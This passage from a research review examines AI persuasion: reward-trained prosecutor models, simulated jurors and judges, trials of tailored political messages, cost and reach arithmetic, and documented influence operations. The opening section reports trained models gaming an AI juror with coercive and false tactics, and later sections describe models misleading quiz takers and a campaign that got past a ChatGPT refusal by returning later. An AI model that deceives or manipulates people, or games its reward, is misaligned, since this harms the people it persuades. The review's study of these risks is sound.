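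Penalising the tactics worked better. Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each type the prosecutor used cut the number by more than half. But persuasion improved less, with the change in the juror's belief growing by only about 27 percent during training, compared with about 75 percent for the smaller model without the penalty. Starting from a model trained to imitate clean speeches by GPT-5.4-mini gave a better balance between persuading the juror and avoiding the tactics. Coercive tactics were easier to remove than false or distorted claims.

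### Whether a model can tell what moves people

The juror is a Qwen model, so the reward measures what persuades that model. The phrase "I urge you to update your belief" became typical of the trained prosecutors. It might well work on a program that has to report a number after every speech, but it seems unlikely to work on a human jury. The same Qwen model also classified the prosecutor's tactics, so any tactic it missed would not be penalized.

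This objection applies much less to Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model, which was trained on changes in real people's attitudes. In a randomised trial, the replies it selected changed other people's attitudes more. The trial was necessary to test the model's predictions, which turned out to be useless for the commercial models in one experiment.

AI judges seem to match human ratings fairly well. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a model and the majority of human raters agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive 72 percent of the time, while pairs of humans agreed 56 percent of the time. But these people were rating arguments, as were the crowd workers who preferred models' replies in Dönmez and Falenska's study, and someone can find an argument persuasive without changing their opinion.

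Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, compared model judgements with recorded changes of mind. They took 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView. In each pair, one reply had earned the original poster's award for changing their view and the other had not. They had eight models play the original poster, read the replies one at a time, and judge whether each reply had changed the poster's view.

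The models were wrong between 41.1 and 46.1 percent of the time, where coin tosses would be wrong 50 percent of the time. The usual measure of agreement beyond chance is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For GPT-5.5, the best of the eight, this is (0.589 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.18. No judge could reach 1, since a poster may never have read some of the replies, or may have been convinced without giving an award. Still, the models agreed with each other considerably more than with people, so they seem to apply a shared standard of persuasiveness that differs from people's.

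Replies whose vocabulary differed from the original post were more likely to convince people, but the model judges were less likely to rate them as convincing. Confident wording helped with people but did not affect the models' ratings. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A developer who used such a judge as a reward would therefore raise the scores by training a model to stay close to what the reader has already said and to cite credentials.

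Simulated readers can fail more badly in a conversation. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their opinion after every message from GPT-5. About half barely changed their opinions, while the rest shifted a lot early on and then drifted partway back. The researchers then had ordinary language models play the reader against a "naive" persuader that only repeated that the proposition was true (or false). On average, this repetition moved the simulated readers more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one case, about internet censorship, repetition moved the simulated reader's belief from 0.03 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-5 left it at 0.03.

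Moore and colleagues also built a simulated reader that keeps an explicit network of related beliefs and updates it after each message. The naive persuader came last of six with this reader, although it had come first and second with the two ordinary simulated readers, ahead of most of the leading commercial models. The new reader is not clearly a better model of people, since its errors in predicting real participants' final beliefs were almost the same as those of the others (0.143 against 0.145). But a developer who trained a persuader on the ordinary readers could have produced a program that repeats itself, and would have needed human participants to find out.

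## Whether tailoring to a person changes minds

Belief-based generation is only worth the trouble for persuasion if the *tailoring hypothesis* is true: an argument adapted to a person's beliefs moves that person more than the best single argument given to everyone. As a quantity,

gain from tailoring = average change after a tailored argument − average change after the best generic argument

and the hypothesis is that this gain is above zero.

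To find out whether knowing about the reader is useful, a trial has to compare the tailored argument with the best generic one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the generic argument moves people 8 points on a 100-point scale, an argument tailored to the reader moves them 9, and an argument tailored to somebody else moves them 5. Tailoring then adds 1 point. A trial that compares the tailored argument with no argument would show an effect of 9 points, but the generic argument would have produced 8 of them. If the comparison is with the mismatched argument, the difference is 4 points, 3 of which arise because the mismatched argument is less persuasive than the generic one.

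Tailoring helps only if people respond differently to different arguments, so the gain can easily be zero. Suppose half the opponents of nuclear power worry about cost and half about accidents, and an argument moves people 10 points if it addresses their own worry and 4 points if it addresses the other. A text about cost alone averages 7 points, and perfect tailoring averages 10. But a system that identifies the worry correctly only 60 percent of the time averages 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 points, and a single text that covers both worries might well beat that.

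### What votes on Debate.org can show

Durmus and Cardie found that prior beliefs help predict how people vote on debates. They predicted which side a voter would give more points in political debates between a liberal and a conservative. Knowing only which debater shared the voter's ideology, they were right 80.4 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent using features of the debaters' language and 50.9 percent by always guessing the more common winner.

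That result is weaker evidence than it looks that beliefs matter more than words, because it includes voters who never changed their minds. Much of it may be liberals giving liberals high scores. Among voters who changed their stance, in debates on all subjects, shared religion and similar stances on the big issues correctly predicted who persuaded them 63.0 percent of the time. The length of the debaters' texts did nearly as well, at 61.0 percent. The language features were also at a disadvantage because they give the same prediction for every voter in a debate. *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (2022) reports a similarly small gap for a later model, which scored 61.1 percent using the speakers' stances and 58.1 percent using the words of the debate.

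Even a perfect prediction of who will change their mind would not show that tailoring works. Suppose every argument against a new tax moves conservatives 12 points and liberals 2, regardless of wording. Ideology then predicts very well who will change, but knowing a reader's ideology doesn't help a writer choose a more persuasive argument. On Debate.org, nobody rewrote a debate for a particular voter. Voters could also see the debaters' profiles, so they may have responded to the debater rather than the argument. Testing whether tailoring works requires a trial that randomly gives some people a tailored argument and others a generic one.

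### Political messages tailored to demographics

Hackenburg and Margetts ran that trial with 8,587 Americans in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024). Microtargeting is the campaigners' word for tailoring messages to individuals or small groups. Each participant outside the control group read a message of about 200 words, written by GPT-4, on one of four issues. The prompt for tailored messages included between one and nine of the participant's attributes, such as age, occupation, religion and party. The prompt for generic messages included no attributes, but it kept the instruction to act as a political persuasion expert. Another group read messages tailored to false attributes, and the control group read nothing. The table shows how many points each kind of message moved people, compared with the control group.

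| Issue | Tailored | Generic | Tailored to false attributes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On average, the tailored messages did 1.4 points worse than the generic ones, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.226). The 95 percent interval implied by the p-value runs from about 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better, so a large benefit from this kind of tailoring is unlikely. On China and NATO, the tailored messages did significantly worse.

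Without the generic group for comparison, the NATO result of 5.62 against 0.96 would have looked like clear proof that tailoring works.

Each additional attribute given to GPT-4 added 0.13 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best case for a position may depend on the issue rather than the reader. GPT-4 may also have misjudged what particular groups believe, or reduced them to off-putting stereotypes. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts say they did not conclude that personalisation is ineffective, since they tested one model with one way of prompting it.

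Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in the two experiments in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, one on immigration (1,862 people) and one on teaching controversial topics in schools (1,819). GPT-4 argued against each participant's initial view. Some participants read a generic message, and others read one tailored to their demographics, party and ideology. Most treatments moved people by 2.5 to 4 points, with no clear gain from tailoring. The researchers estimated that the experiments could reliably detect differences above about 1.5 points.

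The researchers also had a model summarize the main argument of each text in one sentence. The tailored and generic texts made largely the same arguments in different ways. The researchers intended this, because they wanted to hold the quality of the arguments constant. As a result, they mostly tested whether tailoring the presentation helps, and much less whether different people need different reasons.

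### Adverts tailored to personality

Studies of personality have produced more positive results, though mostly from a different comparison. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, used openness to experience, a trait that covers how much someone seeks out new experiences. In four studies, one with 440 British participants and three with about 800 each, people rated the persuasiveness of ten political adverts. Two studies used real Facebook adverts, and in the others GPT-3 or ChatGPT had rewritten adverts for people high or low in openness. The researchers measured mismatch as

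mismatch = |reader's openness − advert's openness|

with both scores in standard deviations. Each extra standard deviation of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.07 or 0.08 points on a five-point scale for the real adverts, 0.03 for ChatGPT's, and 0.01 for GPT-3's, which was not quite significant.

Simchon and colleagues estimate that matching the adverts to personality would persuade an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000. But they counted people as persuaded if they rated the advert above the midpoint of the scale. They did not measure political views before and after, and they did not include a generic advert written for everyone.

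In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) tested a total of 1,788 people on adverts and appeals that OpenAI's models wrote for people with particular personality traits, moral foundations or goals. Of 33 effects, 20 were significant in the expected direction. For example, people who valued loyalty tended to favour a climate speech that appealed to it. However, nearly all of these effects come from comparing messages written for different kinds of people.

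Only the last study, with 297 participants, compared tailored adverts with generic ones. ChatGPT wrote an advert for each person's most extreme trait, as measured by a questionnaire several months earlier. For a weekend in Rome, people who saw the tailored advert first rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who saw a generic one first, and would have paid $117 more for the trip. For Nike sneakers, the gains were 0.17 points and about $5, and neither was significant. An advert for Rome can describe museums to one traveller and nightclubs to another, but a political proposal may give the writer less to choose from.

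In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that political adverts targeted by personality kept their persuasive advantage even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting.

### Debates with GPT-4

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the most cited result in favour of tailoring. The researchers had 900 Americans debate a topic, such as school uniforms, for about ten minutes against another person or GPT-4, and assigned sides at random. In half of the conditions, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants gave their real opinion on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

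Participants who debated GPT-4 with access to this information had 81.2 percent higher odds of ending up in closer agreement with their opponent than those who debated a human without it. GPT-4 without the information raised the odds by 21.9 percent over the same human baseline, which was not significant. The effect of tailoring is the ratio of the two, 1.812 ÷ 1.219 ≈ 1.49, or 49 percent higher odds. With a p-value of 0.04, the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 2 percent to more than 100 percent, so tailoring may have helped very little or a great deal.

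In a later study, Dalmiere and colleagues treated the 81.2 percent as the benefit of personalisation and converted it into a difference of 0.33 standard deviations to plan how many participants they needed. The comparison between the two versions of GPT-4 converts to about 0.22, which takes more than twice as many participants to detect.

In Salvi and colleagues' study, untailored GPT-4 was also weakly persuasive. Debating tended to push people further towards the side they had argued for, except when they debated tailored GPT-4. The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. When they gave it personal information, they also told it to craft arguments "more likely to persuade", so part of the gain could come from that instruction.

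The researchers found no difference in style between the tailored and untailored debates. They suspect that GPT-4 made different points when it had information about the person it was debating. If they are right, the tailored debates came closer to what belief-based generation is meant to do than any of the single-message trials did.

### Donation appeals

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) describes two studies of donation appeals written by people and by language models and tailored to demographic groups. Messages tailored to the wrong group did worst in both studies. Messages tailored to the right group raised more money than generic ones in the second study but not in the first. One proposed reason is that the human writers in the second study wrote for their own demographic group, which is easier than writing for several others. The evidence is useful because it concerns donations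 rather than opinions about a message.

### Why the trials disagree

Reviewers disagree about whether the research shows that tailoring makes text more persuasive. *Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI* gives recent findings more weight than the early doubts about microtargeting, whereas *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that large studies find tailoring adds little over strong generic prompts. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used personalisation. The table lists the comparisons of tailored and generic text, including the 77,000-person trial by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues.

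| Trial | Format | What the model knew | Gain over generic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One message | Demographics and politics | −1.4 points, not significant |
| Argyle and colleagues | One message | Demographics and politics | None detected |
| Matz and colleagues, Rome | One advert | Personality | 0.43 on a seven-point rating |
| Matz and colleagues, sneakers | One advert | Personality | 0.17 on the same scale, not significant |
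| Salvi and colleagues | Debate | Demographics and politics | 49 percent higher odds |
| *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* | One appeal | Demographics | More donations in one of two studies |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Conversation | Demographics, initial view and own reasons | 0.43 points out of 100 |

The dialogue format might explain Salvi and colleagues' result, since it gives a model more chances to use information about the person. But the 77,000-person trial also used conversations and found only a tiny gain. Argyle and colleagues tested six-turn conversations in which GPT-4 was given the participant's background, and these were no more persuasive than a single generic message.

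The type of personal data doesn't explain the disagreement either, since trials with demographic data appear on both sides. A person's own reasons made little difference in the one trial that supplied them, even though they should be the most useful information. More data can also make the writing worse. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT several personality traits, it tended to write a sentence for each trait instead of an advert for the whole person.

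The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. *Sensed but Not Told* cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and personality changed people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on their donations. In one of Matz and colleagues' own experiments, people rated matched messages higher but were not significantly more willing to pay. Ratings probably overstate how persuasive tailored messages are, but this can't explain Salvi and colleagues' result, because they measured agreement with the proposition.

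Tailoring seems to help most when the generic text is weak, and this explanation fits the results best. Hackenburg and Margetts's generic messages came from a prompt that asked for persuasive strategy, and they moved people by 6.2 points. Salvi and colleagues' untailored GPT-4 barely persuaded anyone, and Matz and colleagues' generic prompt asked only for "a short ad". None of these trials varied the strength of the generic text while keeping the tailoring the same, so this explanation is still a guess.

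Tailoring may also work better when it is based on measured responses than on guesses about what suits a group. Hackenburg and Margetts cite a 2023 evaluation by Ben Tappin and colleagues, which found that microtargeting had a clear advantage on some issues. That team tested messages on people, then used machine learning to select the ones that worked best for each group. A language model with a profile in its prompt tailors its messages without such test results.

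### How many people it takes to detect one point

Many of these trials were too small to detect a modest gain. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

Here δ is the true difference between the groups and σ is the standard deviation of people's attitude changes. The 1.96 sets the usual 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

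If σ is 20 points in the example where a generic argument moves people 8 points and a tailored one moves them 9, detecting the 1-point gain takes 2 × 7.84 × 400 ÷ 1, or about 6,300 people per group and 12,500 in total. Showing that the tailored argument beats no argument by 9 points takes only about 80 per group. A trial large enough to show that tailored arguments persuade people can therefore be about 80 times too small to show whether the tailoring added anything.

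A trial on this scale with 150 people per group, the number of debates Salvi and colleagues ran with each version of GPT-4, would have about a 6 percent chance of detecting the 1-point gain. The observed gain would have to be at least 4.5 points to be significant, so any significant gain would be more than four times the true one. If the true gain is small, one would expect striking results from small trials and tiny ones from large trials.

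Asking people's attitudes beforehand can reduce σ a lot. Halving σ to 10 cuts the required sample to about 1,600 people per group. Argyle and colleagues had only about 300 per group, so their participants' answers must have varied much less than in this example for them to detect 1.5 points.

Most of the political trials are compatible with a true gain from tailoring of about half a point. A gain of that size is within Hackenburg and Margetts's interval, too small for Argyle and colleagues to have detected, and close to the estimate from the 77,000-person trial. The lower end of Salvi and colleagues' interval is also just above zero.

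### What this means for belief-based generation

None of these trials tested the method that Alshomary and colleagues introduced in 2021. The models in the trials received plain-language descriptions of people, mostly their demographics or personality, rather than their stances. The results still lower expectations for the 2021 method. A strong generic argument from a current model is much harder to beat than one GPT-2 generates without information about beliefs. A person's stances on other topics are also a less direct guide to what might change their mind than their own reasons, and tailoring arguments to those reasons added less than a point.

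The main idea, that people who hold the same view for different reasons need different arguments, has hardly been tested fairly. Argyle and colleagues kept the arguments largely the same, and Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 little information from which to infer anyone's reasons. A fair test would have one current model argue for the same position with no profile, with the reader's stances, and with a stranger's stances. If arguments written with the reader's stances were more persuasive than those written with a stranger's, but no more persuasive than those written with no profile, the model would be using the stances without becoming more persuasive. The test would need thousands of people in each group to detect a gain of one point.

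## The argument that such models enable persuasion on a large scale

Tailoring an argument to its reader adds little in the large political trials. The worry about argumentative language models therefore rests mostly on volume, and it can be set out as an argument with five premises:

1. Models write arguments that persuade about as well as people's arguments do.
2. Each further argument costs almost nothing.
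3. Varying the text, by audience or just at random, makes it more effective or hides the fact that one group produced all of it.
4. The text reaches people who pay attention to it.
5. Opposing messages and defences do not cancel the effect.

If all five hold, a small group could shift public opinion on a scale that used to require a political party, a government or a very large company.

The average shift in a population is roughly a product:

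average shift = share of people reached × share of those who pay attention × effect on an attentive person × share of the effect that survives

If any factor is near zero, the product is small, however large the others are. Better writing increases the effect on an attentive person, and cheaper writing can increase the share of people reached, but only if the cost of writing was keeping that share low.

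### Models against human persuaders

Many studies compare a model's persuasiveness with that of people who have no reason to try hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid both the human persuaders and the people they tried to persuade. In the main experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question and earned money for correct answers. Most of them chatted during the quiz with a persuader who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, or another participant, who earned money whenever the quiz taker chose the assigned answer.

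Quiz takers chose the answer their persuader was assigned to argue for 67.5 percent of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9 percent of the time when it was a person. People who took the quiz without a persuader got 70.2 percent of the questions right. Accuracy fell to 55.1 percent when Claude argued for the wrong answer and to 62.4 percent when a person did. DeepSeek v3, tested in a follow-up, was not significantly more persuasive overall than the human persuaders, but it was also better than they were at misleading people.

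The human persuaders were not professionals. They wrote about 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70, and the rules forbade them to search the web. Few people care deeply about a quiz answer, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that giving one up has no social consequences.

Votes are harder to change. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), people talked briefly with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. In the United States in 2024, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and a model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland in 2025, opposing voters moved by about 10 points. These effects are larger than researchers usually find for video adverts,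 but the trials had no human persuaders, so they allow only an indirect comparison between models and people.

In *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, Josh Goldstein and colleagues (2024) took articles from real covert propaganda campaigns and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, write new ones making the same points. Among the Americans surveyed, about 24 percent of those who read nothing agreed with an article's main claim, compared with 47 percent of those who read the original and 44 percent of those who read GPT-3's version.

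*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* reports that some studies find models at least as persuasive as people and others find them less persuasive, with context explaining much of the variation. These results are enough for the argument, which only requires models to be roughly as persuasive as people. Most of the evidence also comes from models much less capable than current ones.

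### What a million arguments cost

Providers charge by the token, at rates that differ between models and change often. Assume $2 per million tokens that the model reads and $10 per million that it writes, which is a plausible order of magnitude for a capable commercial model. A 200-word message is about 270 tokens. With a 300-token prompt, it costs

300 × $0.000002 + 270 × $0.00001 ≈ $0.0033

or a third of a cent. A million different messages cost about $3,300. A person paid $16 an hour who takes 15 minutes over each one would cost $4 million.

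Even at ten times these token prices, the model would be more than a hundred times cheaper than a human writer. But the saving matters mainly to a campaign that needs a different text for each person, either because variety is useful in itself or because the persuasion is a conversation. A campaign that sends everyone the same text can pay one writer $4, as it could long before language models existed.

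Conversation is the more important case because it persuaded people more than a written message did in the 77,000-person trial by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. Suppose a model writes seven replies of 300 tokens each, the person's messages average 50 tokens, and the instructions take 500. The model has to reread the whole exchange before every reply, so it reads about 11,200 tokens and writes 2,100, which costs a little over 4 cents. Nine minutes of a human canvasser's time, at the same $16 an hour, costs $2.40.

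Language models cut the cost of the conversation by 98 percent, from $2.40 to $0.04 per person, but a campaign still has to find people willing to talk. If recruiting each person through adverts costs $2, for example, the total falls from $4.40 to $2.04, a saving of about half. As text gets cheaper, the total depends more on the cost of recruitment, which language models do not obviously lower.

### Variety as a disguise

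Covert campaigns used to be detectable because they posted the same text from many accounts. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues warned that a model could remove this clue by wording each post differently. Varied wording might also make a message more convincing, since ten people who seem to have reached a view separately are better evidence for it than one person repeating it ten times.

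Operators of influence campaigns now use language models to write posts for several accounts at once. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, who asked ChatGPT for seven posts in a single prompt. Six of them appeared on six different X accounts. OpenAI could connect the posts because it had the prompt, but a social media platform would have seen only six accounts with differently worded opinions.

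Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect this to go much further. They describe groups of AI personas that coordinate without a human directing each step, join communities, imitate their members and create a false appearance of agreement. Their article in *Science* is a policy argument about what such systems could do, and it reports no measurements of whether a swarm changes anyone's mind. In the cruder operations that OpenAI has described, people typed prompts asking for batches of comments and had other accounts post them.

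Besides wording, investigators linked accounts by when they were created, which countries page administrators logged in from, and whether the accounts promoted one another. A language model changes none of these, so it hides the links between accounts better from casual readers than from a platform that can see account data.

### Reaching people who pay attention

Political campaigns have long had persuasive messages and the money to distribute them, but they still struggle to change votes. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined the results of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising, and added nine experiments of their own. Their best estimate of the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero.

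They did find effects in two rare situations. Some campaigns succeeded when the opposing candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign had put a lot of work into identifying persuadable voters. Researchers also found an effect from contact long before election day when they measured it immediately, but it faded.

The field experiments can be reconciled with the chatbot trials. Lin and colleagues measured opinions right after the conversation, when field experiments sometimes find effects too. The effects they found were smallest in the US presidential race, where most people already had firm views. Their participants had also agreed to take part in a study, so they read the messages, whereas a voter can throw a leaflet away or close a chat window.

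According to Nature Asia's (2025) summary of the trials, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and the effects may not carry over to real politics. If knowing this made participants more resistant, a covert persuader might have a larger effect on each reader, but it would still need to get people to read its arguments.

With invented figures for reach and attention, the product looks like this. An operation puts its text in front of 5 percent of voters, and one in ten of those reads it with care. The effect is 9.4 points, the average in the 77,000-person trial, and 40 percent of it is left after a month:

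0.05 × 0.10 × 9.4 × 0.4 ≈ 0.02 points

Doubling the persuasiveness of the text would bring this to 0.04. Now suppose instead that a company runs an assistant that half of all voters already use and read attentively. The same effect gives

0.50 × 1 × 9.4 × 0.4 ≈ 1.9 points

which is a hundred times as much and could matter in a close election. The second figure is generous, since people who ask an assistant for a recipe would not put up with nine minutes on tax policy. But it suggests that the argument applies better to whoever controls a popular assistant than to an outsider with a cheap text generator and no audience.

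### What influence operations have achieved

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. The most detailed public evidence on how the groups behind these operations use language models comes from OpenAI. By October 2025, when it published *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, the company had reported on more than 40 networks that broke its rules, including networks involved in scams and hacking.

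OpenAI rates influence operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution. Category 1 is activity on one platform that does not spread. Category 3 covers activity in several communities on several platforms. In Category 4, mainstream media have picked up the material, and in Category 5, prominent people have amplified it. The table draws on the February 2026 report and three later OpenAI reports: *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026).

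| Operation | Main use of ChatGPT | Observed reach | Category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defence of an alleged cult leader in Argentina | Articles and comments | Pages with a few hundred followers; some articles on regional news sites | Low 4 |
| Pro-Russian commentary in Africa | Articles and posts | Largest page had about 3,000 followers; articles on news sites | Low 4 |
| Posts for accounts around Rybar | Batches of posts | 57 to over 150,000 views per post in one batch | High 3 |
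| Chinese posts on US tariffs and technology | Comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| Fake institute promoted from Russia | Promotional posts | Few views; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low 3 |
| Russian front think tank in Latin America | Internal reports | Operators claimed coverage by news outlets | 5 |

The Rybar batch comes close to a natural experiment. One prompt produced all the posts, so their quality was probably similar, yet the most viewed post got more than 2,600 times as many views as the least viewed. The most viewed post came from an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least viewed from one with 827. OpenAI concludes that the gap was probably due to follower counts. Six posts are a small sample, but it is hard to think of another explanation for a gap that size.

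Some operators have little need for generated arguments. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the fake institute's website and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere, some of them credited to the wrong scholars. The operators wanted to look authoritative, and copying real research did that better than generating new text.

The Latin American front was the first operation disrupted by OpenAI that the company rated Category 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the front's operators mostly used the models to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign content. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that much of the front's published work was original research by local employees who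 apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operation that got furthest therefore relied on employees it had deceived. An Iranian operation in the same OpenAI report also depended on people, since editors had to accept the almost 100 articles it placed under invented bylines.

OpenAI's reports are biased towards failed operations because they cover only those the company caught. OpenAI can also observe only the use of its own models. In the February report, ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, but the user returned about two weeks later with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. Chinese operators were running open models on their own machines, where no company could monitor them. OpenAI is also an interested party, particularly in the June report, which concerns campaigns against AI data centres and against the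 company itself.

Reach is not persuasion, either. The Breakout Scale records how far a message travelled, and nobody surveyed the 150,000 viewers.

### Advertising in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated adverts in the US midterm elections of November 2026, according to a count by the fact-checking organisation Poynter reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). That is more than 3,000 times the figure for 2024. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party produced about 90 percent of the adverts.

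The growth is real, but the ratio is high mostly because the starting point was so low: it implies a 2024 total below about $62,000. The AI-made adverts counted by early September also accounted for less than 3 percent of spending on political adverts. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted 164 of them, with just under $80 million behind them, and called this an undercount. Total spending on political adverts had already reached almost $3 billion by 9 August, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026).

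Most of these adverts have little to do with argumentative language models. The Wesleyan researchers looked for AI disclaimers, news coverage, artificial-looking visuals and deepfakes, which are videos of people doing or saying things they never did, so they would not have noticed an ordinary advert with a script written by a chatbot.

The $187 million also includes the cost of showing the adverts. A campaign that can make a video for a few dollars still pays the usual rate for airtime, so the total is better evidence that distribution is still expensive than that persuasion has become cheap.

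None of the counts measures an effect on voters. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, wrote ten days before the vote that the electoral impact was yet to be seen, and a count of spending can't measure that impact even after the vote. The 2024 campaigns provide little evidence either. The Social Science Research Council lists three presidential candidates who offered voters a chatbot version of themselves and a state candidate who used a synthetic voice to phone people. All four got wide press coverage and lost, but they were unlikely to win from the start.

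### Rivals, platforms and forgetting

If both sides in an election send equally good chatbots to the same voters, the effects should largely cancel. But one party's side ran nine out of ten of the AI-made adverts in the midterm figures, which is a reason not to count on this. Cancellation also requires an opponent who notices the campaign, and foreign operations often choose subjects that no one is campaigning on from the other side, such as a court case in Argentina or a dispute over arms exports from South Africa.

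However, Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) in which conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories.

Platforms remove much of this material. The operators of the campaign against Takaichi reported losing almost 200 accounts within days, and the surviving posts OpenAI found had hardly any viewers. But removal can be slow. The fake institute's website dated from February 2025, and OpenAI did not publish its findings until August 2026.

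There is better evidence on how quickly the effect fades. In the 77,000-person trial, more than half of it had gone after a month, and *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports that about a third remained after more than a month. An operator could have the model talk to people again, which would cost another 4 cents each.

A second conversation would probably not work as well as the first. In the quiz experiment, Claude started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about one point per question, to roughly 4 points by the tenth. The human persuaders did not become less persuasive. Claude's decline came mainly from questions on which it argued for the wrong answer, so people seem to have learned from noticing when it misled them. An honest persuader might therefore stay persuasive for longer than a dishonest one.

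### Sceptics and those who warn

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. They wrote that producing more misinformation will not increase its influence, because there is already far more than people read and a small minority who seek it out do most of the reading. Better quality will not add much influence, because producers could already make misinformation as convincing as they needed. They also argued that personalisation has small effects and that reaching individuals remains costly.

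Later evidence supports the claim that producing more misinformation does little to increase its audience, since the OpenAI cases include many posts that nobody saw. The claim that better quality would make little difference has held up less well. In the 77,000-person trial, the newer version of GPT-4o was clearly more persuasive than the older one, so there was room for improvement. Language models can also hold patient one-to-one conversations with a million people, which producers of misinformation could never have offered before.

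Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues had warned about such conversations. They expected language models to bring in new actors by lowering costs, to make new tactics possible and to produce text that is more persuasive and harder to detect. The OpenAI reports describe commercial operators, including a for-hire outfit in Pakistan and a private Chinese company working for provincial governments. It is unclear whether cheap text brought them into the business, since firms sold fake engagement well before ChatGPT. Operators now routinely produce varied text. The public record contains no case in which generated arguments measurably moved opinion in a population.

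The central disagreement is whether anyone can get people into long conversations with a persuader they did not choose. Simon, Altay and Mercier's reasoning fits posts, articles and adverts, which compete for attention with everything else on a screen. It fits less well when people already bring their questions to a chat assistant, because demand is no longer the obstacle. Most of the threat reports concern outsiders who lack an audience, and the poor results of these outsiders are weak evidence about what a developer with an audience could achieve.

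### Harms that need no change of mind

Generated text can do some damage through volume alone. People judge what others think partly by counting visible opinions, and anyone with enough accounts can change the count. Suppose an online forum has 1,000 real comments on a planned wind farm, 600 against and 400 in favour. If one operator adds 500 comments in favour, the 60 percent majority against the project becomes a 60 percent majority for it (900 of 1,500), even though nobody has changed their mind. At a third of a cent per comment, the text costs less than two dollars, though the accounts would cost more.

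Schroeder and colleagues call this "synthetic consensus", in a passage Newton quotes in *Malicious AI swarms could hijack democracy and may even go unnoticed*. They consider it dangerous because a crowd's opinion is informative only if its members judge independently. Local politicians who read the wind farm comments might act on the false majority, and opponents might stop speaking up. It is not known how often either happens. The Argentine operation tried something similar by commenting on its own articles, but reactions were in single digits, so it can't have looked like a large crowd.

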